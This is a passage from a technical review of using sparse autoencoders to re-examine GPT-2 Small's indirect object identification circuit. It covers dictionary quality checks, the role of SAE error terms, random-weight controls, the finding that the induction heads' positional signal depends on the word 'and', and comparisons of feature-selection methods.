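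Nainani and colleagues only partly explain what determines which name the model suppresses when both are repeated. Both the model and the DoubleIO circuit do better when the indirect object comes first in the prompt. The researchers trace part of this effect to the previous-token head L2H2, which attends much more strongly to whichever name appeared first.

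## Checking that the dictionary preserves the behaviour

Before researchers redo a circuit with features, they need to know whether the dictionary keeps the information that the circuit uses. If an SAE rebuilt a layer's output well on average but lost the signal that a name is repeated, no feature would stand for that signal, and a search through the features would either find nothing or wrongly attribute the signal's role to other features. A low reconstruction error on ordinary text doesn't rule this out, since very little ordinary text looks like an IOI prompt. Researchers can check directly by splicing the reconstruction into the model and testing whether the model can still do the task.

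### Dictionaries for the attention layers of GPT-2 Small

Kissane and colleagues trained one SAE for each of GPT-2 Small's 12 attention layers, so they could run this check on every layer of the head-level IOI circuit. Each head in a layer first computes a weighted average of the value vectors at the tokens it attends to, which gives 64 numbers. The layer then multiplies the results of all 12 heads by a matrix to get its output. The SAEs rebuild the 768 numbers that exist just before this last step, with the heads side by side:

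$$\mathbf z_{cat}=[\mathbf z_1,\mathbf z_2,\dots,\mathbf z_{12}]$$

Kissane and colleagues expected to find the same features before and after the last step because that step is linear, but each number is tied to one head only before it. They trained one dictionary per layer, rather than one per head, so that a feature could draw on several heads. Ten of the dictionaries have 24,576 features, and the ones for layers 5 and 7 have 49,152.

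Their general measure of quality is *loss recovered*. If $L$ is the model's ordinary prediction loss, $L_{SAE}$ its loss with the reconstruction spliced in, and $L_0$ its loss with the layer's output set to zero, then

$$\text{loss recovered}=1-\frac{L_{SAE}-L}{L_0-L}$$

Suppose splicing in an SAE raises the loss from 3.0 to 3.1. If zeroing the layer raises it to 3.5, the SAE recovers 80% of the loss. If zeroing raises it to 8.0, the same SAE recovers 98%, although it still raises the loss by 0.1. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that zero ablation may be too harsh a baseline and that it makes SAEs at different places in a model hard to compare. They recommend recording the raw losses as well.

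By this measure, their GPT-2 Small dictionaries recover between 76% and 99% of the loss, with an average of 3 to 21 features active on each token. Two of the researchers also inspected 30 randomly chosen features per layer, excluding those that were almost never active, and found a clear explanation for about 80% of them. The samples are small, so the figures for individual layers are imprecise. For layer 8, the figure is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 41% to 77%.

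### Tracing a feature back to heads

Comparing features with the older account also requires a way to say which heads produce a feature. Kissane and colleagues have two. The first uses only the decoder weights. A feature's direction $\mathbf d_i$ has 768 coordinates, 64 for each head, so they cut it into 12 slices and compare their lengths:

$$h_{i,k}=\frac{\lVert\mathbf d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_{j=1}^{12}\lVert\mathbf d_{i,j}\rVert}$$

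If a direction has a slice of length 0.8 for one head, a slice of length 0.6 for another, and zeros elsewhere, the two heads get 57% and 43% of the credit. The score doesn't depend on the prompt, so it can't show which head activated the feature on a given prompt.

The second method, *direct feature attribution* (DFA), does this. Leaving out biases, a feature's activation before the ReLU is a sum with one term per head,

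$$f_i^{pre}=\sum_{k=1}^{12}\mathbf w_{i,k}\cdot\mathbf z_k$$

where $\mathbf w_{i,k}$ is head $k$'s slice of the encoder weights. Each $\mathbf z_k$ is itself a weighted sum over tokens, so researchers can split the activation by source token too. They have to hold the attention pattern fixed to do so. DFA can therefore show that a feature's information came from the first "John", but not why the head attended there.

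The attributions mostly agree with earlier descriptions of individual heads. Features for repeated tokens in layer 3 trace back to L3H0, one of the duplicate-token heads, and features that predict a name from the context trace back to the name movers L9H6 and L9H9. Other features depend on several heads, so they don't fit naturally into a list of heads and their jobs. In a two-layer model, Kissane and colleagues found a feature that is active in questions beginning with "Which", and three heads each accounted for more than 10% of the variation in its activity.

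### Splicing the dictionaries into the IOI circuit

Kissane and colleagues replaced the attention output with its reconstruction on IOI prompts, one layer at a time, a test Makelov and colleagues had also used. They measured the logit difference between the two names and the KL divergence from the original model's predictions. For comparison, they replaced the layer's output with its average over prompts with three unrelated names, which roughly indicates how much the task depends on that layer.

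| Layer | Active features per token | Loss recovered | Features rated interpretable | IOI logit difference with the SAE spliced in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 99% | 97% | Lower |
| 1 | 20 | 78% | 87% | About the same |
| 2 | 16 | 90% | 97% | About the same |
| 3 | 15 | 84% | 77% | About the same |
| 4 | 15 | 88% | 97% | About the same |
| 5 | 20 | 85% | 80% | About the same |
| 6 | 19 | 82% | 77% | About the same |
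| 7 | 19 | 83% | 70% | Lower |
| 8 | 20 | 76% | 60% | Lower |
| 9 | 21 | 83% | 77% | Higher |
| 10 | 16 | 85% | 80% | Higher |
| 11 | 8 | 89% | 63% | Higher |

The general scores don't reliably predict the IOI results in the last column. Layer 0 has the highest loss recovered but fails on IOI, while layer 1 has nearly the lowest and passes. Layer 1's pass doesn't mean much, because none of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit is in that layer. The results for layers 5 and 6 are more informative, since those layers contain the induction heads.

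The dictionaries for layers 9 to 11 look best when judged by logit difference alone, but their KL divergence is relatively high, and Kissane and colleagues conclude that the reconstructions are probably breaking something. An invented example shows how both can happen. Suppose that the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.70 and "John" 0.02, and that splicing in an SAE changes these to 0.30 and 0.005. The logit difference rises from 3.56 to 4.09, because "John" has lost proportionally more than "Mary". But most of the probability is now on other words, and the KL divergence is about 0.37 if those words all gain in proportion.

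The KL divergence isn't enough by itself either, because a large one wouldn't reveal whether the damage had anything to do with IOI.

Kissane and colleagues suspect that the late-layer dictionaries lack features for the negative name movers, which would explain the higher logit difference. They did not test this, and it can't fully explain the result for layer 9, which has no negative name mover.

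They also spliced in several dictionaries at once, grouped by the classes of heads that Wang and colleagues had described, and recomputed each reconstruction from the altered activations in the layers below. The reconstructions preserved the behaviour in the layers with previous-token heads (2 and 4) and induction heads (5 and 6). The groups that included layer 0, the S-inhibition heads (7 and 8) or the name movers and negative name movers (9 to 11) had significant errors. This ruled out an end-to-end feature circuit for IOI. Such a circuit would have to pass from the duplicate-token heads through the S-inhibition heads to the name movers, and the dictionaries lose information at each stage. Kissane and colleagues could use features to study only the middle of the circuit, which is where their finding about the word "and" comes from.

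They guess that the middle layers do better because these layers use general features, such as one for any repeated token, while the late layers need a separate feature for each name that might come next. There would be many such features, each rare in the training text, so an SAE would have few chances to learn each one.

An experiment on artificial data makes this guess more plausible. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known directions. About 20 directions were active at a time, and some were far more common than others. They then trained four types of SAE, each with the right number of features and the right sparsity. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all of the recovered directions were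 among the most common. This shows that an SAE can reconstruct most of an activation while missing nearly all the rare directions. However, the experiment didn't include the older type of SAE that Kissane and colleagues used, and its artificial activations lacked correlations that real ones have.

### What the error term may hide

Adding the error term back lets researchers remove one feature at a time from an otherwise intact model. But the features might then seem to explain the behaviour fully when much of it depends on the error term.

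One can at least measure the error term's effect. In layer 5, Kissane and colleagues found three features whose removal each lowered the IOI logit difference by more than 0.2 on average, while removing the error term had only a minor effect by comparison. They also broke down the name mover L9H9's attention to the second name, along the path from layer 5 through the S-inhibition head L8H6. Eight pairs of features explained 62% of the variance in these attention scores, and all the terms that involved an error explained about 15%. So the error term is a modest problem in this part of the circuit, as expected from the splicing test.

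The problem is much larger in a circuit described in *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a report from the AI Safety Camp research programme. The team studied a feature circuit that Marks and colleagues had found in Gemma-2 2B, which chooses the verb form after phrases like "The girls that the assistants hate". When the team replaced the error terms of the residual-stream SAEs at the last token with their averages in all but the final two layers, faithfulness fell to 0.13. Restoring about 25 important features around layers 18 and 19 to their original values then raised it to roughly 0.8. So the features that decide the verb form are in the dictionary, but the model seems to compute them partly from information in earlier error terms. A diagram of the circuit would show the right features but not everything they are computed from.

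These scores come from prompts on which the model clearly preferred the right verb. The team dropped the rest because dividing by a tiny logit difference had produced extreme values, the same problem that Miller and colleagues had with IOI. For one circuit of about 1,000 nodes, this filtering lowered mean faithfulness from 0.83 to 0.53.

The team's favoured explanation is that the model builds some features over several layers, and that the unfinished versions end up in the error terms because no single layer's SAE can represent them. The error terms may also contain ordinary features that the SAEs never learned. A commenter on the report suggested that a reconstruction without its error might be unlike anything the model normally produces, causing later layers to malfunction. The team replied that inserting the error terms from a prompt that needs the other verb form pushes the model towards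 that form. This would be hard to explain if the errors carried no information about the prompt, but removing them could also make later layers malfunction.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for structure in the error itself, using SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear map $B$ that predicts the error from the original activation and treated the remainder as a second kind of error (constants omitted):

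$$\boldsymbol\varepsilon(\mathbf x)=B\mathbf x+\mathbf n(\mathbf x)$$

$B$ explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the errors, depending on the SAE, and a similar fit explained 70% to 95% of the variance in their squared length. If the errors were random noise, $B$ would predict nothing. A linear part this large suggests that the dictionary consistently misses some directions, as it would if it lacked features for them.

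The nonlinear remainder $\mathbf n(\mathbf x)$ is more worrying than the linear error. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, wider dictionaries with the same number of active features had a smaller linear error, but the nonlinear error stayed about constant as a share of the activation's variance. Engels and colleagues conclude that the nonlinear error probably does not consist of features the dictionary has not yet learned. They also trained a new SAE on each part. The one for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were slightly harder to interpret. These differences are small, and in some other layers the nonlinear error shrank a little with width. Both parts worsened the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

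This suggests a test of the guess about rare names. If the late dictionaries fail on IOI because they lack features for particular names, much of their error on IOI prompts should be linear, and a wider dictionary should reduce it. The dictionary might have to be much wider, because Engels and colleagues also found that large SAEs do badly on mostly the same tokens as small ones. They tried to predict the error from the SAE outputs of earlier parts of the model, since this could make error terms in circuits easier to trace, but those outputs accounted for at most about 10% of the error.

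The size of an error is also a poor measure of the harm it does. Wes Gurnee reported in 2024 that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changes the model's predictions much more than moving it the same distance in a random direction. This comparison made SAE errors look pathological, but it ignored the fact that real activations vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. Later that year, in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) instead used the difference between two unrelated activations as the direction. These moves changed the predictions about as much as the SAE errors did, although the match varied considerably from layer to layer. SAE errors therefore seem to do about as much damage as a realistic change of the same size. They are probably not unusually destructive, but it would be a mistake to treat them as background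 noise.

Describing an activation as a sum of features may also be incomplete. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes artificial activations built from SAE features. Real activations usually sit on a plateau, a region in which small changes hardly affect the model's output. The artificial activations lacked these plateaus, even when their features matched those of real activations in some statistical and geometric properties. Which features occur together, and how strongly, may therefore matter to the model in ways that a list of active features doesn't capture.

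### Controls with random models and random dictionaries

A dictionary could also pass the usual quality checks without capturing anything the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. To score a feature, they had one language model write an explanation of it from examples. They then showed a language model texts with certain tokens marked, and asked it to judge from the explanation whether the feature was active on those tokens.

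In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well as features from the trained ones. The gap was larger for the smallest models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores could distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one. When Heap and colleagues replaced the embedding of every token in a trained model with fresh noise each time it occurred, the scores were close to chance.

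The likely reason is that a random network still treats the same token in much the same way each time. An SAE can therefore find a feature that is active on one particular word, and such a feature is very easy to explain. Heap and colleagues checked this by measuring how widely each feature's activity is spread over different tokens,

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\ln p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activity that falls on token $t$. A feature that is active on a single token has $H=0$, and one that is equally active on four tokens has $H=\ln 4\approx1.39$. In the trained models, the spread grew from layer to layer. In the random ones it tended to stay low. So the SAEs did find something different in the trained models, and the researchers don't claim otherwise, but the interpretability scores failed to register it.

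This is a reason to be careful with the "interpretable" column for GPT-2 Small. Its highest figures, 97%, are for layers 0, 2 and 4, and Kissane and colleagues describe the features of layers 0 to 3 as mostly syntactic, many of them responding to a single token or a pair of tokens. People rather than a language model rated these features, but nobody has run the random-weights control on these dictionaries, so some of the early features might look just as clear in an untrained network. The splicing test on IOI is safer in this respect, because a random model can't do IOI and its dictionary would have no behaviour to preserve.

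Korznikov and colleagues used the opposite control, in which the model is trained and part of the dictionary is random. In their strictest versions, they froze either the decoder or the encoder at random values. In a milder version, which they call soft-frozen, each decoder direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. They tested these controls mainly on Gemma-2 2B.

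| Test | Fully trained SAE | Soft-frozen SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

They conclude that good scores on these tests don't prove an SAE has found meaningful features. This seems right, but the soft-frozen directions are less random than their name implies. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 to a learned direction. Two random directions in the model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves room for a lot of learning. The strict versions did clearly worse on some tests. With a frozen decoder, the SAE explained 58% of the variance and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the features had an interpretability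 score above 0.7.

For work on circuits, it would be more useful to compare a trained dictionary with a frozen one on the circuit's own task. None of these four tests involves such a task, but Makelov and colleagues included a frozen-decoder control in their study of IOI.

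## What features added to the account of indirect object identification

Wang and colleagues showed that the S-inhibition heads pass on a signal about where the repeated name first appeared, but they could not say what this signal consists of. Much of it comes from the induction heads in layers 5 and 6, and the dictionaries for these two layers preserve the model's behaviour on IOI. Kissane and colleagues therefore looked for the signal in these layers' features. They concluded that it depends on the word "and", and this result is probably the strongest case for redoing a known circuit with features.

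### From hundreds of features to three

They began with layer 5, setting one feature at a time to zero at the second mention of the subject (S2). Hundreds of features are active at this token on at least one prompt, but only the three mentioned earlier lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2 (about 6% of its usual value) when zeroed.

Kissane and colleagues also removed each feature only from the values that the S-inhibition heads read, to test whether these features act through the known circuit. The same three features stood out, as the head-level account would predict.

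The next step was to work out what the three features respond to by looking at the texts on which each is most active. All three are active on repeated tokens and depend on an earlier "and". Features 7515 and 27535 matter on BABA prompts, which begin "When John and Mary went to the store". They seem to indicate that the repeated token's earlier mention came before "and". Feature 44256 matters on ABBA prompts, which begin "When Mary and John" instead, and seems to indicate that the earlier mention came after "and".

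The same procedure gave similar results in two other layers, although nobody was looking for "and" there. In layer 6, the most important features were one for a repeated name that was earlier followed by "and" and a similar one that also activates on inexact repeats. In layer 3, which contains the duplicate-token head L3H0, Kissane and colleagues label the top feature as a repeated token that was "previously followed by" "and" or "or". But in their example texts, the "and" or "or" comes before the earlier mention, as in "and Flores drove to", followed later by another "Flores". They describe their inspection of the layer-5 features as shallow, and this error shows how easily a label can be wrong.

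### Testing the reading without the dictionary

Kissane and colleagues then proposed that the positional signal is "solely determined" by whether the name came before or after "and". They could test this without any SAE. They ran the model on an IOI prompt but replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at S2 with the outputs from an altered prompt. If $m$ is the average logit difference, they measured

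$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{m_{\text{altered}}-m_{\text{zero}}}{m_{\text{full}}-m_{\text{zero}}}$$

where $m_{\text{altered}}$ is the result with the altered outputs, $m_{\text{zero}}$ the result with the same outputs set to zero, and $m_{\text{full}}$ the result for the untouched model.

In one experiment, the altered prompts had different names and extra text both at the start and between the two mentions of the subject. For example, the BABA prompt about John and Mary might become "It was a nice day. When Paul and Anna went to the store in the rain, Paul gave a drink to". This changes the names' absolute positions and the distance between the two mentions, but the repeated name still comes before "and". The model recovered 93% of the effect, which is strong evidence against Wang and colleagues' guess that the signal is mostly the distance between the two mentions.

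In the other experiment, the altered prompts differed from the originals only in using "alongside" instead of "and". This change did far more damage than the other three together, and the model recovered only about 43%. Five other replacements had broadly similar effects.

| Replacement for "and" | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| plus | 67.8% |
| with | 46.9% |
| alongside | 43.6% |
| comma | 34.5% |
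| besides | 33.2% |
| including | 28.9% |

### Is "and" the whole positional signal?

Neither experiment changed the order of the names. In the IOI templates, the name before "and" is always the first of the two, so the 93% result fits a signal based on order just as well as one based on "and". Only replacing "and" distinguishes between the two explanations.

Kissane and colleagues take the 43% result to refute the alternative that the signal is general, such as "this is the second name in the sentence". The result does rule out order as the whole signal, because more than half of the effect disappeared while the order stayed intact, but order could still carry part of it. Nainani and colleagues found that the previous-token head L2H2 attends much more strongly to whichever name came first, so this head might be one place where information about order enters.

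However, the 43% doesn't prove that something besides "and" contributes to the positional signal. Zero on this scale means that layers 5 and 6 write nothing at S2, which also removes the information that the name is a repeat. The S-inhibition heads may need that information to attend to S2 at all, and it survives when "alongside" replaces "and". The features might also respond weakly to "alongside". The identity of the name is a less likely explanation, since the first experiment changed the names along with two other things and lost only 7 percentage points.

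If the model responded only to the token "and", replacing it with "plus" should do as badly as replacing it with "including", but "plus" recovers more than twice as much. The layer-3 feature is also active after "or" and "&". The model may be responding to any construction that joins two names, of which "and" is the most common. The evidence suggests that the signal depends mostly on which side of a joining word the name stood. The two experiments don't support the stronger claim that it is "solely determined" by "and".

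A prompt that separates order from "and" would help settle this. In "After lunch and John's call to Mary, John gave a drink to", the repeated name follows "and" but comes before the other name. The activations at the second "John" should work like those from an ABBA prompt if "and" carries the signal, and like those from a BABA prompt if order does. Makelov and colleagues' position label, Pos, records which name comes first, so it can't distinguish the two on the standard templates either.

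The percentages also describe only the part of the logit difference that depends on what layers 5 and 6 write at S2, while other heads, including L3H0, still work from the original prompt. And the experiments tested a signal inside the model rather than its answers. If the "and" account is right, the model should choose the right name less confidently when the prompt itself joins the names with "alongside". Checking this would be a simple test of whether the finding helps to predict behaviour.

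### How the name movers use the signal

Kissane and colleagues also used features to examine how the signal reaches the name movers, along the path from layer 5 through the S-inhibition head L8H6 to the name mover L9H9. Leaving out normalisation, biases and the weight with which L8H6 attends to S2, the path adds the following to L9H9's attention score for a given name:

$$s=(W_{OV}\,\mathbf a)^{\top}\,W_{QK}\,\mathbf r$$

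Here $\mathbf a$ is the layer-5 attention output at S2, $W_{OV}$ belongs to L8H6, $W_{QK}$ belongs to L9H9, and $\mathbf r$ is the residual stream at the name. Neither $\mathbf a$ nor $\mathbf r$ is easy to interpret as a whole. But one dictionary writes $\mathbf a$ as a sum of features $\mathbf d_p$ with strengths $f_p$, and another writes $\mathbf r$ as a sum of features $\mathbf r_q$ with strengths $g_q$. Substituting these sums gives

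$$s=\sum_{p,q} f_p\,g_q\,T_{pq}+\text{terms with an error},\qquad T_{pq}=(W_{OV}\,\mathbf d_p)^{\top}\,W_{QK}\,\mathbf r_q$$

The numbers $T_{pq}$ form a lookup table of how much each layer-5 feature at S2 makes the name mover attend to a token with a given residual-stream feature. The table depends only on the weights, while the prompt determines the feature strengths $f_p$ and $g_q$. For example, if $f_p$ were 2, $g_q$ were 5 and $T_{pq}$ were $-0.3$, the pair would lower the attention score by $2 \times 5 \times 0.3 = 3$.

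Eight pairs of query and key features explained 62% of the variance in the scores for attention to the second name in the prompt, measured over 100 prompts. The pairs combine four query features with two key features. Three of the query features are the ones from the ablation experiment. The fourth, feature 3047, also responds to a repeated token that came after "and". It had not stood out when features were removed one at a time, perhaps because feature 44256 plays much the same role. The two key features are active on names after "and".

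The sign of the effect depended on the order of the names:

| | BABA | ABBA |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the prompt | When John and Mary went to the store, John | When Mary and John went to the store, John |
| What the layer-5 features indicate at the second "John" | A repeat that came before "and" | A repeat that came after "and" |
| Name after "and" | Mary, the right answer | John, the wrong answer |
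| Effect on attention to that name | Higher | Lower |

L8H6 shifts the name mover's attention away from the subject on ABBA prompts, as expected of an S-inhibition head, but towards the indirect object on BABA prompts. Kissane and colleagues conclude that the S-inhibition heads partly do "IO-boosting" on BABA prompts, a role absent from the head-level account.

This adds detail, but the contrast may be less sharp than it looks. Attention weights depend only on the differences between scores, so raising Mary's score by 1 has the same effect as lowering every other token's score by 1. Measuring how much of the effect comes from boosting would also require knowing this path's contribution to the first name's score. The analysis also covers only one of several paths between S-inhibition heads and name movers.

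The lookup table also shows how to work around a poor dictionary. The SAEs for layers 7 and 8 lose information needed for IOI, so features of those layers can't describe what the S-inhibition heads write. Kissane and colleagues avoided these features by using the weights of L8H6 directly. The resulting explanation has features at both ends and an attention head in the middle.

### A feature circuit for each order of names

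A second group reached similar conclusions by a different method. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, trained SAEs on the attention outputs of GPT-2 Small and transcoders on its MLPs. With a transcoder in place of each MLP and the attention patterns held fixed, the model becomes a graph of features in which each feature's activation is

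$$a_u=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{v} k_{v,u}\,a_v\Big)$$

where the sum runs over earlier features $v$ and $k_{v,u}$ is the strength of the connection. Every connection is linear, so the contribution of one feature to the next is exact and needs no approximation.

Ge and colleagues find a circuit by working backwards from the output and scoring each feature by its activation times its gradient. They discard a feature as soon as its score falls below a threshold and stop the gradient there, so an earlier feature gets no credit for influence that passes only through discarded features. Most methods compute all the scores before discarding any features. On 20 IOI prompts, their circuits recovered more of the output than circuits of the same size found in the usual way.

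The activation of the output in the graph also equals the sum of the scores of the features where the graph starts, so researchers can measure how much a circuit explains without ablating anything. Backup heads therefore can't distort the result. But the method fixes the attention patterns, and the answer in IOI depends mainly on where the name movers attend. A circuit that takes those patterns from the full model doesn't explain the hardest part of the task. Ge and colleagues therefore trace the important attention scores back to features in a separate step.

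They applied the method to one prompt in each order and report strong agreement with the known heads. The agreement is good but incomplete. Seven of the ten heads they list belong to the same class in the circuit Wang and colleagues described, but L3H2, L4H1 and L7H6 are not in that circuit.

The features differed much more than the heads. On the BABA prompt, the circuit works roughly as follows:

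1. At "Mary", a feature marks the name as the second of two things joined by "and".
2. At the second "John", an induction feature indicates that "and" came after the earlier "John".
3. At the final "to", another feature uses this information to look for a name that follows "and".
4. The name mover attends to "Mary" because of the mark from step 1, and copies the name.

This can't work on the ABBA prompt, where "Mary" comes before "and". GPT-2 attends only to the current and earlier tokens, so its activations at "Mary" can't depend on the "and" that follows. A different feature marks "Mary" as a central person or object in the text. The repeated "John" then suppresses the search for a name after "and", and the name mover attends to the central name instead. This could also explain why both key features that Kissane and colleagues found respond to names after "and", since only those names can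 be marked by a feature that depends on "and".

Two research groups thus found "and" features in separately trained dictionaries, and Kissane and colleagues credit Keith Wynroe with related observations made independently. The dictionaries were quite different, with an average of 127 active features per token in Ge and colleagues' layer-5 SAE and 20 in the other group's. The "and" features are therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run. The detailed steps are less certain because they rest on two prompts. Ge and colleagues call their interpretation non-rigorous and warn that it might not generalise.

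### Could researchers have found this with heads?

Part of the finding follows from the definition of an induction head. On a BABA prompt, the induction heads at the second "John" attend to the token after the first "John", which is "and". The head-level account therefore already implied that L5H5 writes something about "and" at the second "John". The feature that Ge and colleagues found there raises the logit of "and", although "and" is not the next word. Someone who had converted the head's output at that token into logits might have noticed this in 2022.

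In the ABBA case, the token after the first "John" is "went", and the head has to pick up information, already present at "went", that two names joined by "and" came before it. In both cases, the head attends from the second "John" to the token after the first "John", so the attention pattern looks the same. All three layer-5 features come mostly from this head, so listing it among the 26 heads doesn't show that it writes different things on the two kinds of prompt.

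The experiments that confirmed the finding don't require a dictionary. A researcher could have replaced each word of the prompt in turn, transplanted the outputs of the induction layers, and seen which replacement did the most damage. The prompts are short enough that this would have taken few runs. But Wang and colleagues expected to find the signal elsewhere, and their test with a longer opening could rule out explanations of the signal but not identify it.

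Features therefore led to the hypothesis, which changing the prompts then confirmed. This is still a substantial contribution, because a list of heads gives little indication of which hypothesis to test. The finding did not make the circuit more faithful, because it describes what known heads write and adds no parts, so the circuit still preserves 87% of the logit difference.

### Using sparse codes to find the heads

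Sparse dictionaries can also identify the heads in a circuit without explaining what they do. In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, O'Neill and Bui (2024) trained a small SAE on the outputs of all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small, averaged over the tokens of each prompt. They used only ten prompts. Five were IOI prompts, and in the other five a third name replaced the repeated one, so there was no right answer.

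They then reduced each head's output on each prompt to a single code, the index of its most active feature. A head gets a high score if many of its codes occur only on the IOI prompts. In a second version, a pair of heads gets a high score if it often produces combinations of codes that occur only on IOI prompts. Neither version requires ablations or a measure of the model's performance.

O'Neill and Bui compared the scores with the known circuit using the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen head from the circuit scores higher than a randomly chosen head outside it. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They compared their method with three earlier ones. ACDC removes connections one at a time and keeps those that matter, HISP ranks heads by a gradient-based estimate of importance, and subnetwork probing learns which parts to switch off. Where the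 table gives two numbers for a method, the first is for replacing activations with those from altered prompts and the second is for setting them to zero.

| Method | Single heads | Connections or pairs of heads |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.777 / 0.424 | 0.589 / 0.447 |
| HISP | 0.728 / 0.728 | 0.836 / 0.836 |
| Subnetwork probing | 0.797 / 0.479 | 0.707 / 0.393 |
| Sparse codes | 0.853 | 0.840 |

The sparse codes did best in both columns, though their lead over HISP in the second is much smaller than the variation between training runs (a standard deviation of 0.016). They also found both negative name movers, which ACDC tends to miss, and took seconds to run, while ACDC takes hours.

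O'Neill and Bui next tested a circuit of the highest-scoring heads by replacing every other head's activations with those from a prompt with the subject's name swapped. Their circuit had 40 heads and a logit difference of 3.62, compared with 4.11 for the known circuit of 26 heads and 3.55 for the full model. Their circuit therefore matches the full model more closely than the known one does, but it needs 14 more heads. They describe it as slightly worse because its logit difference is lower than the known circuit's. They also chose the cut-off that best matched the known circuit, which nobody could do for a behaviour without a published circuit.

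It isn't clear how much the sparse codes add to the heads' own activations. O'Neill and Bui also ranked heads by how much their average output differed between the two kinds of prompt. With ten prompts, this ranking did worse than the codes, but with about 500 it scored 0.80 to 0.85 on IOI, nearly the same as the codes. The main advantage of the codes may be that they need fewer examples.

These codes also have little in common with the features in the "and" finding. The SAE has 200 features for vectors of 768 numbers, so it compresses the activations instead of expanding them. Training it on more prompts made the results worse, and O'Neill and Bui did not work out what the codes mean. Scoring against the known circuit can't reveal anything that circuit lacks. Their result therefore supports sparse codes as a quick way to find heads, but gives little evidence about whether features explain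 IOI better.

### Choosing features by activity or by effect

O'Neill and Bui selected heads by comparing their activity on different prompts, while Kissane and colleagues selected features by removing them and measuring the effect. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) explain why these two approaches can give very different answers and measure the difference.

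Suppose two coordinates of an activation have the same value on every ordinary prompt, and the model's output depends only on the second. The first coordinate then predicts the output perfectly on those prompts, but changing it alone doesn't change the output. Recording activations on more ordinary prompts couldn't reveal this, because the two coordinates never differ there.

Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this point and propose ranking features by the estimated effect of an intervention,

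$$\alpha=\mathbb E\left[\Delta(\mathbf H)^{\top}\nabla F(\mathbf H)\right]$$

where $\mathbf H$ is the activation, $\Delta(\mathbf H)$ is the change that the intervention makes to it, and $F$ is the model's output, such as the log-probability of the right answer. The gradient $\nabla F$ takes one backward pass per prompt. To estimate the effect of removing a feature, one sets $\Delta$ to minus that feature's contribution to the activation.

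They compared this gradient estimate with a linear probe, which predicts the output from a feature's activity. The tests used GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, and covered eleven tasks, including IOI. When removing a single feature changed the output, the gradient correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for the probe. In one example, a Gemma model completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature ranked first by an activity-based method barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

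The probe's score looks worse than guessing partly because the probe reads only the last token of the prompt. It predicts no change for a feature that is never active there, and Guo and colleagues count this as a wrong prediction. On GPT-2, about 37% of the selected features had a real estimated effect but a predicted change close to zero, mostly for this reason. Averaging activity over all tokens removed most of this problem, but the probe still overestimated the effects.

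In IOI, the "and" features act at the second mention of the subject, several tokens before the end, so a method applied only to the last token would miss them. A search for features whose activity varies with success might also miss them. Each "and" feature is active mainly for one order of names, and the model nearly always gets both orders right, so the feature's activity is a poor predictor of whether the model will succeed.

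Ranking by intervention has limits too. The gradient is reliable for small changes, but when Guo and colleagues pushed activations to five times a feature's usual maximum, most of the estimates were off by more than half. Kissane and colleagues avoided this problem by removing each feature, but removing one at a time can still miss features that do the same job. Measuring a feature's effect also doesn't establish what the feature means. Kissane and colleagues had to look at the texts on which the three features were active to connect them with "and". This fits Guo and colleagues' view that activity remains useful for proposing candidates, while claims about effects need an intervention.

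## Testing features against labelled variables

Researchers know much of the information the IOI circuit has to pass along: who the indirect object is, who the subject is, and which of them came first. They can label every prompt with these facts, use the labels to compute a direction for each fact, and check whether an SAE trained without labels does as well. Makelov and colleagues ran this comparison on GPT-2 Small. Mueller and colleagues later ran a similar comparison on other tasks and larger models, and concluded that SAE features are no better than neurons.

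### A dictionary built from labels

Makelov and colleagues give each IOI prompt $p$ three labels: the names IO and S, and Pos, which records whether the indirect object comes first (ABBA) or second (BABA). To get the direction for one value of a label, they average a head's activation over all prompts with that value and subtract the average over all prompts:

$$\mathbf u_{IO=x}=\mathbb E\left[\mathbf a(p)\mid IO(p)=x\right]-\mathbb E\left[\mathbf a(p)\right]$$

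The directions for S and Pos have the same form. The overall average plus three directions then approximates any activation:

$$\hat{\mathbf a}(p)=\mathbb E[\mathbf a]+\mathbf u_{IO=IO(p)}+\mathbf u_{S=S(p)}+\mathbf u_{Pos=Pos(p)}$$

This is a *supervised dictionary*. It has several hundred directions, mostly for names, and three are active on any prompt. Each direction has the same strength whenever it is active, so the dictionary is less flexible than an SAE, whose features can vary in strength. The researchers used 20,000 prompts to compute dictionaries for the queries, keys, values and outputs of the 26 heads in the circuit, and checked them on another 5,000.

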